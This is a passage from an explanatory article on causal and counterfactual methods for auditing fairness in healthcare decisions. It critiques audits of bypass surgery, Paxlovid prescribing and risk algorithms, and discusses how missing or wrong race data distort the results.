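| Only a stent works | 28.1% / 26.5% | +1.6 (−1.5 to 4.8) | 26.0% / 27.2% | −1.2 (−6.7 to 4.3) |
| Neither works | 32.7% / 34.0% | −1.3 (−3.7 to 1.2) | 26.6% / 35.3% | −8.7 (−10.8 to −6.6) |

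In Zhang and colleagues' study, women who would benefit from surgery were 7.7 percentage points less likely than men to get it (the paper gives this as 7.7%). In relative terms, they were 31% less likely, and the corresponding figure for Black patients is 32%.

Surgeons operated on 29.6% of men and 26.9% of women, a gap of 2.7 percentage points. The gap was almost three times as large among the patients with most to gain. If the estimates are right, this larger gap matters more than the overall one.

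The team repeated the analysis with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and concluded that the findings were the same. In the group that needed surgery, the gaps were similar, at 6.1 points for women and 7.4 for Black patients. But among patients for whom only a stent would work, women were now 5.4 points more likely than men to get surgery, and the interval (3.3 to 7.5) excluded zero. If so, women are missing surgery when it would help them and getting it when it would harm them, which suggests poor selection of women for surgery rather than a general reluctance to operate on them.

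Neither version shows that doctors responded to a patient's gender or race. The formula averages over the patients actually in each group, so a gap can also come from differences in age, other illnesses or anything else that influences the choice of procedure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the causes are unknown. They note that the choice often involves cardiologists, surgeons, patients and families, and can depend on a hospital's capacity.

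### Did insurance matter?

When Zhang and colleagues removed insurance and neighborhood deprivation from the models, no gap changed by more than one point. The gap for women who would benefit from surgery fell from 7.7 points to 7.6, and the gap for Black patients stayed at 7.2. They suggest that the rest of a large medical record is highly correlated with social conditions, so adjusting for thousands of diagnoses and prescriptions indirectly adjusts for insurance and deprivation too.

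That is possible, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Unlike the adjustment in the earlier clinic example, this formula doesn't remove the part of a racial gap that is due to insurance. If every patient had the same chance of benefiting, the formula would return each group's actual surgery rate, whatever variables the models used. Insurance can change the result only by changing the estimates of who would benefit and of how closely benefit is related to getting surgery. So if some Black patients missed surgery because they couldn't pay for it, the 7.2-point gap would include them in both versions.

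The test therefore doesn't rule out that insurance influenced who got surgery. The audit also didn't compare insured with uninsured patients, which would have tested this more directly.

### Two outcomes that nobody observes together

Principal fairness depends on which combination of the two potential outcomes each patient has. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) therefore classes it among the quantities that require the joint distribution of potential outcomes, which even a randomized trial can't supply. Researchers have still used trials to study it by making extra assumptions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) uses a trial to test whether giving judges a risk score reduces the differences in how they treat similar defendants.

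Imai and Jiang assume monotonicity, which means that treatment never causes the bad outcome in someone who would otherwise have avoided it. The group "only a stent works" would then be empty, and the sizes of the other three could be calculated from the average risks. This assumption is plausible for detention, which rarely makes anyone commit a crime, but much less plausible for surgery, which can itself cause a heart attack.

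Zhang and colleagues reject monotonicity for most of medicine and assume independence instead. Under that assumption, once we know everything in a patient's record, learning that they had a heart attack after surgery doesn't help us predict whether they would have had one with a stent. This is also hard to believe, because a record never captures everything about a patient's arteries or habits, and a patient with worse arteries than the record suggests is at higher risk with either procedure.

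The choice between these assumptions can reverse an audit's conclusion. Suppose a hospital has 100 women and 100 men with severe disease, and 100 of each with mild disease. In severe disease, the risk of a heart attack is 50% with a stent and 40% with surgery. In mild disease, it is 20% with a stent and 0% with surgery. Surgeons operate on 30% of men regardless of severity, on 40% of women with severe disease and on 20% of women with mild disease.

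| Patients for whom only surgery works | If surgery never harms | If the outcomes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disease, of each sex | 10 | 30 |
| Mild disease, of each sex | 20 | 20 |
| Share of these men who get surgery | 30% | 30% |
| Share of these women who get surgery | 27% | 32% |

Among patients who would benefit from surgery, women get it less often than men if we assume monotonicity, but more often if we assume independence. Both assumptions fit the same records, so we can't tell from the records which is right.

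An auditor can at least try a range of assumptions. Imai and Jiang use the ratio ξ, the number of patients whom treatment would harm divided by the number it would help. Among patients with the same record,

share who would benefit = (risk without treatment − risk with treatment) / (1 − ξ)

With severe disease, ξ = 0 gives 0.1 / 1 = 10%, and ξ = 2/3 gives 0.1 / (1/3) = 30%, as in the table. Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, place both assumptions on a single scale with an odds ratio. In this example, it is

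(both work × neither works) / (only surgery works × only a stent works)

The ratio is 1 under independence and grows without limit as the data approach monotonicity. If unrecorded severity raises the risk with both procedures, the true value is probably between these extremes. The Columbia audit reports results only for a ratio of 1, so we don't know whether the gaps it found would remain at a higher ratio.

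The team also tested its method on 5,000 artificial patients and recovered gaps of about 20 points that it had built into the data. But it generated each patient's two outcomes independently, given their recorded characteristics, as the method assumes. The test therefore shows that the calculation works when this assumption is true, but not how well it works otherwise.

The audit also requires the record to contain every confounder. Doctors choose a treatment partly based on an angiogram, an X-ray of the arteries that shows how many are blocked and where. The models didn't include angiogram results, and diagnosis codes are a poor substitute. If patients with more blocked arteries get surgery more often, surgery will look more dangerous than it is, and the models will put too few patients in the group that needs it. If men and women differ in how many of their arteries are blocked, this could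 also create or hide a gap between them. Auditors can sometimes calculate how wrong a result could be when a confounder is missing, but they can learn little about the effect of missing angiograms by dropping insurance and deprivation from the models.

### Did more than half of the patients have a heart attack?

The largest response group in the audit, for men and women and for Black and other patients, was "neither works". Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that these patients would have a heart attack within a year whichever procedure they had. This is not credible. In the hospital's records, 57% of men and 71% of women had a heart attack within a year of surgery, as did 49% of men and 60% of women after a stent. For Black patients, the rates were 76% and 68%. (The paper's appendix says that men had the higher rates, but its own table shows that women did.)

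Other studies found rates about a tenth as high. *Treatment for Stable Coronary Artery Disease* pooled 15 trials, in which 4.3% of patients had a heart attack within a year of bypass surgery and 3.1% to 4.6% did after a stent, depending on the type of stent. In a trial of patients with disease in all three main arteries, summarized in the American College of Cardiology's *Fractional Flow Reserve Versus Angiography for Multivessel Evaluation 3* (2021), 5% had a heart attack within five years of surgery and 8% did after stents. The tendency of trials to enroll healthier patients than hospitals treat can't explain a roughly tenfold difference. Even among 181 patients with severe coronary disease and weakened hearts, *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Brings Better Benefits to Heart Failure Hospitalization* reports that 4.3% had another heart attack within a year of surgery and 8.8% did after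 a stent.

The most likely explanation is that the Columbia data count old heart attacks as new ones. Many people get a stent or a bypass because they have just had a heart attack. If the hospital enters that diagnosis when the patient goes home, or repeats it at a follow-up visit, the data show a heart attack in the year after the procedure. Two other results fit this explanation. The models predicted heart attacks unusually well, with an AUC of about 0.9, which would be easy if the diagnosis was already on file. And in most groups of patients, surgery was least common among those only surgery would help and most common among those neither procedure would help, which is presumably the opposite of what doctors trying to prevent heart attacks would do.

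If this is right, the "neither works" group consists largely of patients who arrived with a heart attack, and no procedure could have prevented an event that had already happened. The 8.7-point gap between Black and other patients in this group might still be a real disparity in who gets surgery after a heart attack. But it wouldn't show that patients who would respond equally got unequal treatment, and the same doubt applies to the figures for women.

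The sizes of the response groups are a useful check on any audit of this kind. In *Assessing Racial Fairness of Dialysis Allocation in End-Stage Renal Disease*, an earlier audit of 6,422 patients with kidney failure, Zhang, Richter and colleagues estimated that about 80% would survive for a year without dialysis. They recognized that this was too high and suggested that some patients recorded as untreated had received dialysis that the hospital never coded. That casts doubt on the audit's main finding, that Black patients in this group were 13 percentage points more likely to get dialysis.

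The overall surgery rates at Columbia are more reliable because they don't depend on the heart attack data. Surgeons operated on 23.4% of Black patients and 29.6% of others, though the audit excluded everyone whose race was missing from the records. To learn whether the difference affects patients who would have benefited, researchers could repeat the audit using new hospital admissions for heart attack, leaving out the first weeks after the procedure. They should also examine deaths, since someone who dies during surgery may never have a heart attack recorded.

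### Need that arises before the decision

Coston and colleagues prefer treatment counterfactuals partly because these reflect the needs people have now, whatever caused them. They describe a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Her school might decide that she doesn't need a tutor if it considered how she would have done as a boy, but it would give her one if it considered how she would do without a tutor. Similarly, a patient whose heart disease got worse because she had no regular doctor still needs treatment for it.

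But these criteria don't count the earlier neglect as unfair. Suppose that, with prompt diagnosis, surgery could help 40 of 100 patients in each of two groups. Doctors diagnose one group late, so surgery can now help only 20 of its patients, and the other 20 have moved into "neither works". The hospital operates on 80% of the patients it can help in each group, preventing 32 heart attacks in the promptly diagnosed group and 16 in the other. It satisfies principal fairness as long as the two groups also have equal surgery rates within each of the remaining response groups. Imai and Jiang acknowledge that a criterion based on potential outcomes may inherit past biases.

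The Columbia audit included only patients who had received one of the two procedures, so it missed anyone whose doctor prescribed only drugs or never diagnosed the disease. If doctors are slower to refer women with chest pain to a cardiologist, the women who would have gained most from surgery may be missing from the data.

Auditors can recover some of this information by reporting how many patients fall into each response group, as well as how often each group gets treatment. Zhang and colleagues found that Black patients and women were more likely to be in the "neither works" group and less likely to be in the "both work" group. With reliable outcome data, such a difference would be a reason to look for delays in diagnosis and referral, even at a hospital that chose fairly between surgery and stents.

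## What can be concluded when important causes are unmeasured?

When an important cause is missing from the records, an auditor usually can't put a single figure on a gap in treatment. The auditor may still be able to give a range, or work out how strong the missing cause would have to be to overturn the finding. An audit of COVID-19 treatment in the United States did both, and found that Black patients who would have died without Paxlovid were less likely than white patients to get it, unless some unrecorded factor mattered slightly more than diabetes did. Attribute counterfactuals are harder to determine, because two causal models can fit the same records perfectly and imply opposite conclusions about the same patient.

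### From a single figure to a range

Suppose a disease would kill 90 of 100 patients without treatment, and doctors treat 50 of them. Nobody knows which 90 patients would die untreated. But only 10 would survive untreated, so at least 40 of the 50 treated patients must be among the 90. The treatment rate among patients who would otherwise die is therefore between 44% (40 of 90) and 56% (50 of 90), no matter how the doctors chose whom to treat.

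This is an example of partial identification, where data can't determine a quantity exactly but can still limit it to a range. Another example is the earlier trial, in which the drug could be saving anywhere from 20% to 60% of patients.

Sometimes the range is useless. If 30 of the 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 30, they might have treated all of the patients who needed it or none of them. Recorded characteristics can narrow the range, as in this invented example:

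| | Older | Younger | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Would die untreated | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Treated | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Treated, of those who would die | 21 to 24 | 0 to 3 | 21 to 27 |

Only three of the older patients would survive untreated, so at least 21 of the 24 treated older patients would die without the drug. The treatment rate among all patients who would die without it is now between 70% and 90%.

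### Records from before the drug existed

These examples assume we know how many patients would die untreated. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) estimate this from a period before the drug existed. They then check one half of counterfactual equalized odds, which is whether doctors, once they had the drug, gave it at equal rates across groups to patients who would have died without it. Some of these patients would have died even with the drug, and principal fairness would consider them separately. Byun and colleagues respond that separating them would require much stronger assumptions, and that guidelines for new drugs tend to focus on high-risk patients.

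The method doesn't require the records to contain every reason for a doctor's choice. Instead, it needs two assumptions about stability over time:

1. Patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk of dying untreated in both periods.
2. Within each racial group, the patients who would die untreated have the same mix of recorded characteristics in both periods.

Among patients with a given record, let t be the share who got the drug and m the share who would die without it. The treatment rate among those who would die is then at least (t + m − 1)/m and at most t/m, and always between 0 and 1. With t = 0.5 and m = 0.9, the limits are 44% and 56%, as in the first example. The auditor calculates both limits for each kind of record, then averages each limit across the kinds, weighting each kind by its share of the patients who died before the drug arrived. The calculation uses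 no outcomes from after the drug arrived, so an audit can begin soon after the drug comes into use.

### The Paxlovid audit

Byun and colleagues applied the method to US records from a national collection, using 87,584 COVID-19 patients from before Paxlovid was available and 77,412 from afterward. All of them met the official criteria for the drug. The models used age, diabetes, obesity and four heart, lung and blood vessel conditions.

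| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got Paxlovid once it was available | 12.7% | 8.1% | 15.7% |
| Died, before it was available | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Black patients had the highest death rate and the lowest treatment rate. But without any assumption about confounding, the range of possible treatment rates among patients who would have died untreated was too wide to be informative for any group. Of every 10,000 white patients, about 121 would have died untreated and 1,274 got the drug, so doctors could have treated all of the 121 or none. The method is more informative when the outcome would be common without treatment.

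The team therefore turned to sensitivity analysis, which epidemiologists were already using in the 1950s in the debate over smoking and lung cancer. They limited how closely the choice of treatment could be related to a patient's fate, among patients with the same record:

1/γ ≤ P(D = 1 | Y(0) = 0, X = x) / P(D = 1 | Y(0) = 1, X = x) ≤ γ

If γ is 1, patients who would die and patients who would survive are equally likely to get the drug once their records match, so there is no confounding. If γ is 1.11, either kind of patient may be up to 11% more likely to get it than the other. The treatment rate among those who would die then lies between

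t / (m + γ(1 − m)) and t / (m + (1 − m)/γ)

With γ at 1.11 and the overall rates in the table, this gives ranges of 11.5% to 14.1% for white patients and 7.3% to 9.0% for Black patients. The two ranges would first meet at a γ of about 1.26. The audit's own thresholds are stricter because it also weighted patients by their characteristics and allowed for sampling error. It found that Black patients' treatment rate was lower than white patients' for any γ up to 1.11, and lower than Asian patients' for any γ up to 1.21.

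To judge whether hidden confounding could be that strong, the team used diabetes, a recorded factor, as a benchmark. They removed it from the list of characteristics and measured how much a patient's predicted chance of treatment changed. The largest change was a factor of 1.09. They concluded that the gaps were real unless some unrecorded factor was more influential than diabetes.

### How strong is this evidence?

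Diabetes is a weak benchmark because it hardly affected prescribing. Byun and colleagues chose it because it raises the risk of severe COVID-19, but it made little difference, probably in part because everyone in the study already qualified for Paxlovid. Other factors could easily change a patient's chances of being prescribed Paxlovid by more than 11%. The seven characteristics did not include vaccination, kidney disease or the number of days since symptoms began, and the last matters a great deal because patients have to start Paxlovid within five days. Age, which the models did include, would have been a more demanding benchmark.

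In another respect, the result is stronger than a threshold of 1.11 suggests. Hidden confounding at that level could close the gap only if it worked in opposite directions in the two groups. Black patients who would die would need to be 11% more likely to get the drug than other Black patients with the same record, while white patients who would die would need to be less likely to get it by the same factor. Most hidden factors would probably work in the same direction in both groups. For example, if doctors could tell who was seriously ill and gave Paxlovid twice as often to patients who would die as to others with the same record, then, based on the overall rates, about 25% of the white patients who would have died and 16% of the Black patients who would have died would have received it. If doctors instead gave it to them half as often, the figures would be 6% and 4%. The relative gap is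 about the same in both cases.

A hidden factor could still explain the gap between Black and white patients if it worked quite differently in the two groups. For example, vaccinated people are less likely to die of COVID-19. If vaccinated white patients were also especially likely to ask for Paxlovid, and vaccinated Black patients were not, the audit would overstate the gap. To explain the gap, the imbalance would have to be about 23% (1.11 × 1.11), which is quite possible. It would have to be 46% to explain the gap between Black and Asian patients, which is less plausible.

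Other research also makes a real disparity more likely. Boehmer, Koumans and colleagues (2022), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Outpatient Treatment of COVID-19*, reported gaps for the first half of 2022. According to *Racial Inequities and Access to COVID-19 Treatment*, the patients at highest risk, particularly those with low incomes or from minority groups, were the least likely to get outpatient treatment. The federal government supplied the pills free to patients, so their price can't explain the difference, though uninsured people may have had trouble seeing a prescriber. Byun and colleagues did not compare patients by insurance status or gender.

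How much the drug would have helped the untreated patients is less certain. *Effect of nirmatrelvir/ritonavir (Paxlovid) on hospitalization among adults with COVID-19*, a 2025 study of 703,647 patients from the same national collection, notes that trials found the drug highly effective but that estimates from ordinary practice vary widely.

### Did the virus change too much?

The first stability assumption is almost certainly false. US regulators authorized Paxlovid on December 22, 2021, just as the Omicron variant was replacing Delta. Omicron was less deadly, and by then more people had immunity from vaccines or earlier infections, so a diabetic patient of a given age was probably much less likely to die in 2022 than a similar patient a year before.

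This has little effect on the results that limit γ, because m is close to zero when deaths are rare and barely changes the formula's result. If white patients' risk of death had fallen from 1.2% to 0.3%, their range at a γ of 1.11 would still be 11.5% to 14.1%.

The second assumption is a bigger concern, because the average depends on which kinds of patients would die. In a hypothetical case, doctors give the drug to 16% of older patients and 8% of younger ones, regardless of race. Before the drug arrived, 75% of the white patients who died were older, compared with 50% of the Black patients who died. The audit would report treatment rates of 14% for white patients and 12% for Black patients. If vaccination then changed who was at risk, so that older people made up 75% of potential deaths in both groups, both true rates would be 14% and the reported gap would be false.

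Vaccine uptake differed by age and race and changed over time, so some shift of this kind is likely. The shift could also have hidden part of a real gap. An auditor could check by repeating the analysis using only the last few months before the drug arrived, or using untreated deaths from places that received it late. The audit shows fairly convincingly that fewer eligible Black patients got Paxlovid. The gap plausibly extended to patients who would have died without the drug, but that conclusion depends on a stability assumption that was less likely to hold during the pandemic than in ordinary times.

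### Hidden causes of an attribute counterfactual

Records from an earlier period can't show what would have happened if a patient had belonged to a different group, because they show each patient in only one group. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that it is almost never possible to recover counterfactual probabilities from observational data alone. Auditors can still examine how much a result depends on their assumptions.

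Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, use two models to test how much hidden confounding could affect a predictor's fairness. In the first, no hidden factor links the entries in a person's record. They build a predictor that is counterfactually fair if this model is correct. In the second, a hidden factor makes the unexplained parts of those entries correlated. They use the second model to generate each person's counterfactual record and measure how much the prediction changes. An auditor can raise the maximum correlation step by step to find the point at which the unfairness becomes unacceptable, then ask experts whether that much confounding is plausible.

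The team tried this on the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used, and on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. For the survey, they predicted each person's health from satisfaction with their job, manager and organization. In both datasets, unfairness rose quickly at small correlations and then leveled off. It stayed below the unfairness of two ordinary predictors, one of which used race.

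This is less reassuring than it sounds. The figures are not directly comparable, because the team scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, rather than by how much those predictions changed for a counterfactual person. The analysis also covers only hidden factors that link the entries with one another. If all the equations are linear, such factors make no difference, because race has the same total effect on each entry with or without them. Factors that link race to the entries can do much more damage.

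### One patient, two verdicts

The care program in the earlier example refers anyone who makes at least five clinic visits a year, and patients in group 1 make two fewer visits a year, on average, than patients in group 0. Belonging to group 1 may cause this difference, perhaps because clinics treat its members worse. Alternatively, group membership may have no effect on visits, and both may reflect a shared history, such as where a patient's family lived when the patient was born. If the records contain only group and visits, both explanations fit them perfectly.

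One patient in group 1 had four visits. The table also includes the repaired rule, which requires five visits for a patient in group 0 and three for a patient in group 1.

| | Group membership causes the gap | Shared history causes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| This patient's visits if in group 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Five visits for everyone | Unfair: refused, but referred if in group 0 | Fair: refused either way |
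| Five visits or three, by group | Fair: referred either way | Unfair: referred, but refused if in group 0 |

The verdict on each rule reverses, and adding more patients, however many, would not show which model is right. Recording the family's neighborhood could help, because the auditor could then compare patients of different groups from the same neighborhood.

Without that information, the auditor can report the tipping point. If group membership accounts for d of the two missing visits, this patient would have had 4 + d visits in group 0. The original rule is unfair to the patient if d is at least 1, that is, if group membership causes at least half of the gap. People who know the local clinics may be able to judge whether that is likely, even if they don't know d exactly.

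Something similar happened in audits of real data from Florida court records of COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* used a causal graph with no route from race to the score, so the score satisfied counterfactual fairness automatically and the entire gap counted as spurious. The paper argues that such a gap can still be unfair. Valério and colleagues trained their own predictors on the same records and allowed race to affect a person's criminal history. Changing white defendants to Black reversed between 27% and 42% of the predictions that a person would not reoffend, depending on the type of predictor. The audits examined different predictors, but much of the disagreement probably comes from the graphs.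 A graph in which race cannot affect a criminal record is hard to defend where police stop Black people more often.

The partial identification method allowed for hidden causes by searching through the models that could have produced the records. Some of the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. For example, the range for the effect of sex through criminal history was −6 to +17 points. These ranges are 95% intervals, so they may leave out some values that the data allow, and which values are most favored depends on the assumptions the search started with. For a worst case, an auditor should report the full range that the data allow.

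### When the causal graph is in doubt

Auditors sometimes let software infer the causal graph from the data, but different programs can produce different graphs. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three standard programs on the same US census income data. One found several routes from sex to income. Another found a direct route from sex but none from race. The third, which allows for hidden common causes, could establish a route only from marital status and left race, sex and age unresolved.

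*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using the records of 299 heart failure patients. The researchers drew one graph with a medical expert and inferred others with four programs, the best of which found 10 of the expert's 27 links. They estimated how gender affected the risk of death under the expert's graph and under one of the inferred graphs. The direct effect was −6.9% under the expert's graph and +3.2% under the inferred one, and the indirect effect was −4.5% and +5.0%, respectively.

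These reversals are weak evidence because the estimates under the expert's graph had standard deviations of more than 39 points, so chance alone could have changed the signs. The changes in the variables' roles are more informative. The inferred graph kept only one mediator, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. Every other variable the team compared, including conditions such as diabetes, changed from a mediator to a confounder. The estimates under this graph were also much more precise, but an auditor shouldn't prefer it for that reason, since a graph that leaves out real causal routes can easily give precise estimates. The expert's graph also has problems, because it relies on one person's judgment and contains loops, which the standard methods don't allow.

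Repeating an audit over many plausible graphs, as Valério and colleagues do, at least shows how much the answer varies. In their test on census data, the predictors seemed not to discriminate against women when the team gave the software no background knowledge, though with great uncertainty. Once the team specified that sex comes before education, work and marriage, the audit found unfairness to women with high confidence. That assumption is very safe. A less safe one, that there was no direct effect in their artificial data, cut one classifier's positive switch rate from 58% to 0.4%. An auditor should therefore report both how stable the result was and which assumptions produced it.

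Unmeasured causes are a problem for group fairness measures too. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024) tested the most common of these measures on 14 standard datasets and found that even minor biases in the data could undermine them.

Zanna and colleagues recommend accepting "unresolved" as a legitimate audit result. They propose that each finding come with a short document recording the graphs the auditor considered, what the data leave out and whether the conclusion changes between plausible models. They have not tested whether hospitals or regulators would use it well, but it would guard against the common mistake of reporting that race has no effect when the software merely failed to find one.

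A remedy can go ahead even when the result is unresolved. For example, replacing the care program's visit count with a better measure of need would help patients whichever model is right.

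## How do gaps and errors in health records distort an audit?

Gaps and errors in health records can hide a disparity, create a false one or reverse its direction. Records may omit a patient's race or get it wrong, and they may show the cost of care when the auditor needs to know how ill the patient was. They also leave out people who never reached a doctor. In the best-known case, a US algorithm seemed fair when researchers compared patients' medical costs, but comparing patients' health showed that it underserved Black patients.

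### Missing race and insurance

An auditor who tests software by changing the race field can fill in that field for every case, but an audit of real decisions depends on what staff recorded. The company Anterior uses AI to review requests for prior authorization, an insurer's advance approval of a treatment. According to *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), race was missing in 86.9% of 7,166 cases, which left 757 white and 164 non-white patients. The company found cases from both groups under 21 of 24 medical protocols, but a protocol counted even if it had just one case from each group, and the average was only about seven non-white patients per protocol.

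Missing race data makes an audit less precise, and can also bias it if the data are not missing at random. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the primary care records of 5.86 million US patients to their census answers to see whose race was missing. It was missing for 17.7% of white patients, 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* found that ethnicity was unknown in 14.9% of English emergency department records, more often for younger patients and those with fewer visits.

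A patient's race is sometimes recorded too late for an audit to use. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.3 million adults whose race was eventually recorded in a national registry of primary care records. For 73% of them it was recorded late, partly because of slow data transfers. The team reconstructed how an audit of the first quarter of 2018 would have looked just after the quarter ended, when 41% of the patients still had no recorded race. Patients whose race was recorded late were older and sicker, so the early audit underestimated illness and testing. For example, it underestimated the diabetes testing rate among Hispanic patients by 5.6 percentage points.

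When every group's figure is too low by the same amount, the gap between groups doesn't change, and most of the national gaps moved only slightly. Local results were less reliable. In Arkansas, the early audit would have found almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than five points. At individual practices, 13% of the estimates were off by more than ten points. A hospital that audits itself every quarter should therefore repeat its old audits as more data arrive.

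*Insights into measuring health disparities using electronic health records* found substantial gaps in insurance data at six of 25 health systems, mostly because of errors in converting the systems' codes to a common format. Staff can correct these errors using the original files. A billing record that shows only who finally paid is harder to correct, as in the earlier example of patients who joined Medicaid during a long stay.

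### Wrong entries and broad categories

Random mistakes in recording race usually make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a clinic refers 50% of one group and 30% of another group of equal size. If staff record 10% of each group as belonging to the other, the apparent rates are 48% and 32%, so the 20-point gap looks like 16 points.

Errors in recorded race distort results more for a small group, because even a low error rate among everyone else can add more people to the group by mistake than it correctly includes. Ouyang and colleagues found that health records and the census disagreed for 8.0% of patients with race in both sources. Based on their counts, about 12,700 patients were Pacific Islanders in the health records, but only about 2,300 of them were also Pacific Islanders in the census. Type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Pacific Islanders than among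 white patients when race came from the health records, and 5.5 points more common when it came from the census.

Forms cause some of the errors. Many patients with more than one race in the census had only one in their health record, and 86% of these patients came from large practices that implausibly had no multiracial patients on file. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* compared a children's emergency department's records with parents' answers and found that the records had the wrong race or ethnicity for 56 of 206 children, including all 15 non-Hispanic multiracial children. *Challenges with quality of race and ethnicity data* (Polubriaginof, Ryan and colleagues, 2019) found that 66% of patients who recorded their own race and ethnicity gave information that differed from their record.

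Broad categories can also hide a group completely. The data behind *Describing characteristics and treatment patterns of patients hospitalized with COVID-19* had no separate category for Native American or Pacific Islander patients, who may have ended up under "Other/Unknown". An auditor could find that this mixed group gets average care even if some of its members get much worse care than others.

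No source of race data is a perfect check on health records. Ouyang and colleagues found that 5.1% of people had different races recorded in two Census Bureau surveys from about the same time. The right source also depends on the audit. A receptionist's guess at a patient's race is a poor record of the patient's identity, but it may be better evidence of how staff perceived the patient than the patient's own answer.

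### Estimating race from names and addresses

When race is missing, auditors often estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding:

P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) · P(first name | race) · P(place | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighborhood is home to 0.2% of the country's Black residents and 0.1% of its white residents. If the auditor ignores first names, a patient with that surname from that neighborhood is twice as likely to be Black as white. The auditor gives the patient a weight of two thirds in the Black group and one third in the white group.

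This can hide the disparity an auditor is looking for. In the invented example below, doctors refer 60% of white patients and 40% of Black patients wherever they live, and the auditor knows each patient's neighborhood but not their race.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 80 | 20 |
| Black patients | 20 | 80 |
| Referred, all patients | 56% | 44% |

The auditor counts each patient in North as 80% white and each patient in South as 20% white. The estimated referral rates are then 53.6% for white patients and 46.4% for Black patients, so a gap of 20 points appears to be about 7. The estimate would be correct if referral depended only on neighborhood. This method can also exaggerate a gap, if Black patients are referred more often than white patients in the same neighborhood but more of them live where referral rates are low for everyone.

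Gosciak and colleagues tested the method on patients whose race data became available later. On average, it brought the estimated rates of illness and testing closer to the true rates, but it clearly improved estimates of the gaps between groups for only three of six health measures. It often overestimated rates for minority groups but never for white patients. It was also much better at identifying Hispanic patients (AUC 0.94) than Native American patients (0.68). Most such estimates of race can't separate Pacific Islanders from Asians, because the Census Bureau's surname tables combine them, so they would miss the diabetes gap that Ouyang and colleagues found.

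### Cost as a stand-in for need

Hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, scores and outcomes for one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 insured Black patients with 43,539 insured white patients from 2013 to 2015.

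The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, less controlled diabetes and more severe anemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, for example, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

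Both findings are true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent $1,801 less a year on those who were Black. Lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including distrust, discrimination, and barriers such as transportation, work and child care. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

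To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the team trained new models to predict different outcomes from the same kind of data, again without race. They also simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, stopping when the next pair to swap were equally sick.

| Method of selection | Black patients' share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 17.7% |
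| New model predicting total cost | 14.1% |
| New model predicting chronic conditions | 26.7% |
| Swapping patients by actual illness | 46.5% |

The 26.7% figure is a better guide than the 46.5% to what a hospital could achieve by predicting illness instead of cost. The paper's abstract presents 46.5% as the result of remedying the disparity, but the simulation behind it uses illnesses recorded during the year the score was meant to predict, and no hospital has that information in advance.

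Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with a small improvement, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83).

Many audits would have missed this bias. A single-field test was impossible because the algorithm had no race field, and a calibration check against cost would have passed. A counterfactual fairness audit could have caught the bias, but only if its causal model included how race affects spending through access to care. Even the number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need because it omits undiagnosed illnesses. The study did not test whether the sickest patients benefit most from the program, which is a question about treatment counterfactuals.

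### When the outcome decides which group is favored

Park, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found that the direction of a bias can depend on the outcome an auditor chooses. They studied 42,525 Medicaid patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. Medication can treat this disorder, but only 8.6% of Black patients got it, compared with 24.1% of white patients. The team imagined a clinic that didn't have enough medication for everyone and used a model to find the patients at highest risk.

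The researchers defined high risk in four ways: being in the top tenth for total medical costs, emergency room costs, emergency psychiatric admission costs or number of psychiatric diagnoses. Models for the two psychiatric outcomes flagged white patients more often, while those for total and emergency room costs flagged Black patients more often.

A model that flags more Black patients doesn't necessarily favor them. Among the patients flagged for high total costs, Black patients were sicker than white patients and had average costs of $77,200, compared with $49,400 for white patients. This resembles what Obermeyer and colleagues found, but averages over all flagged patients don't show whether Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally ill.

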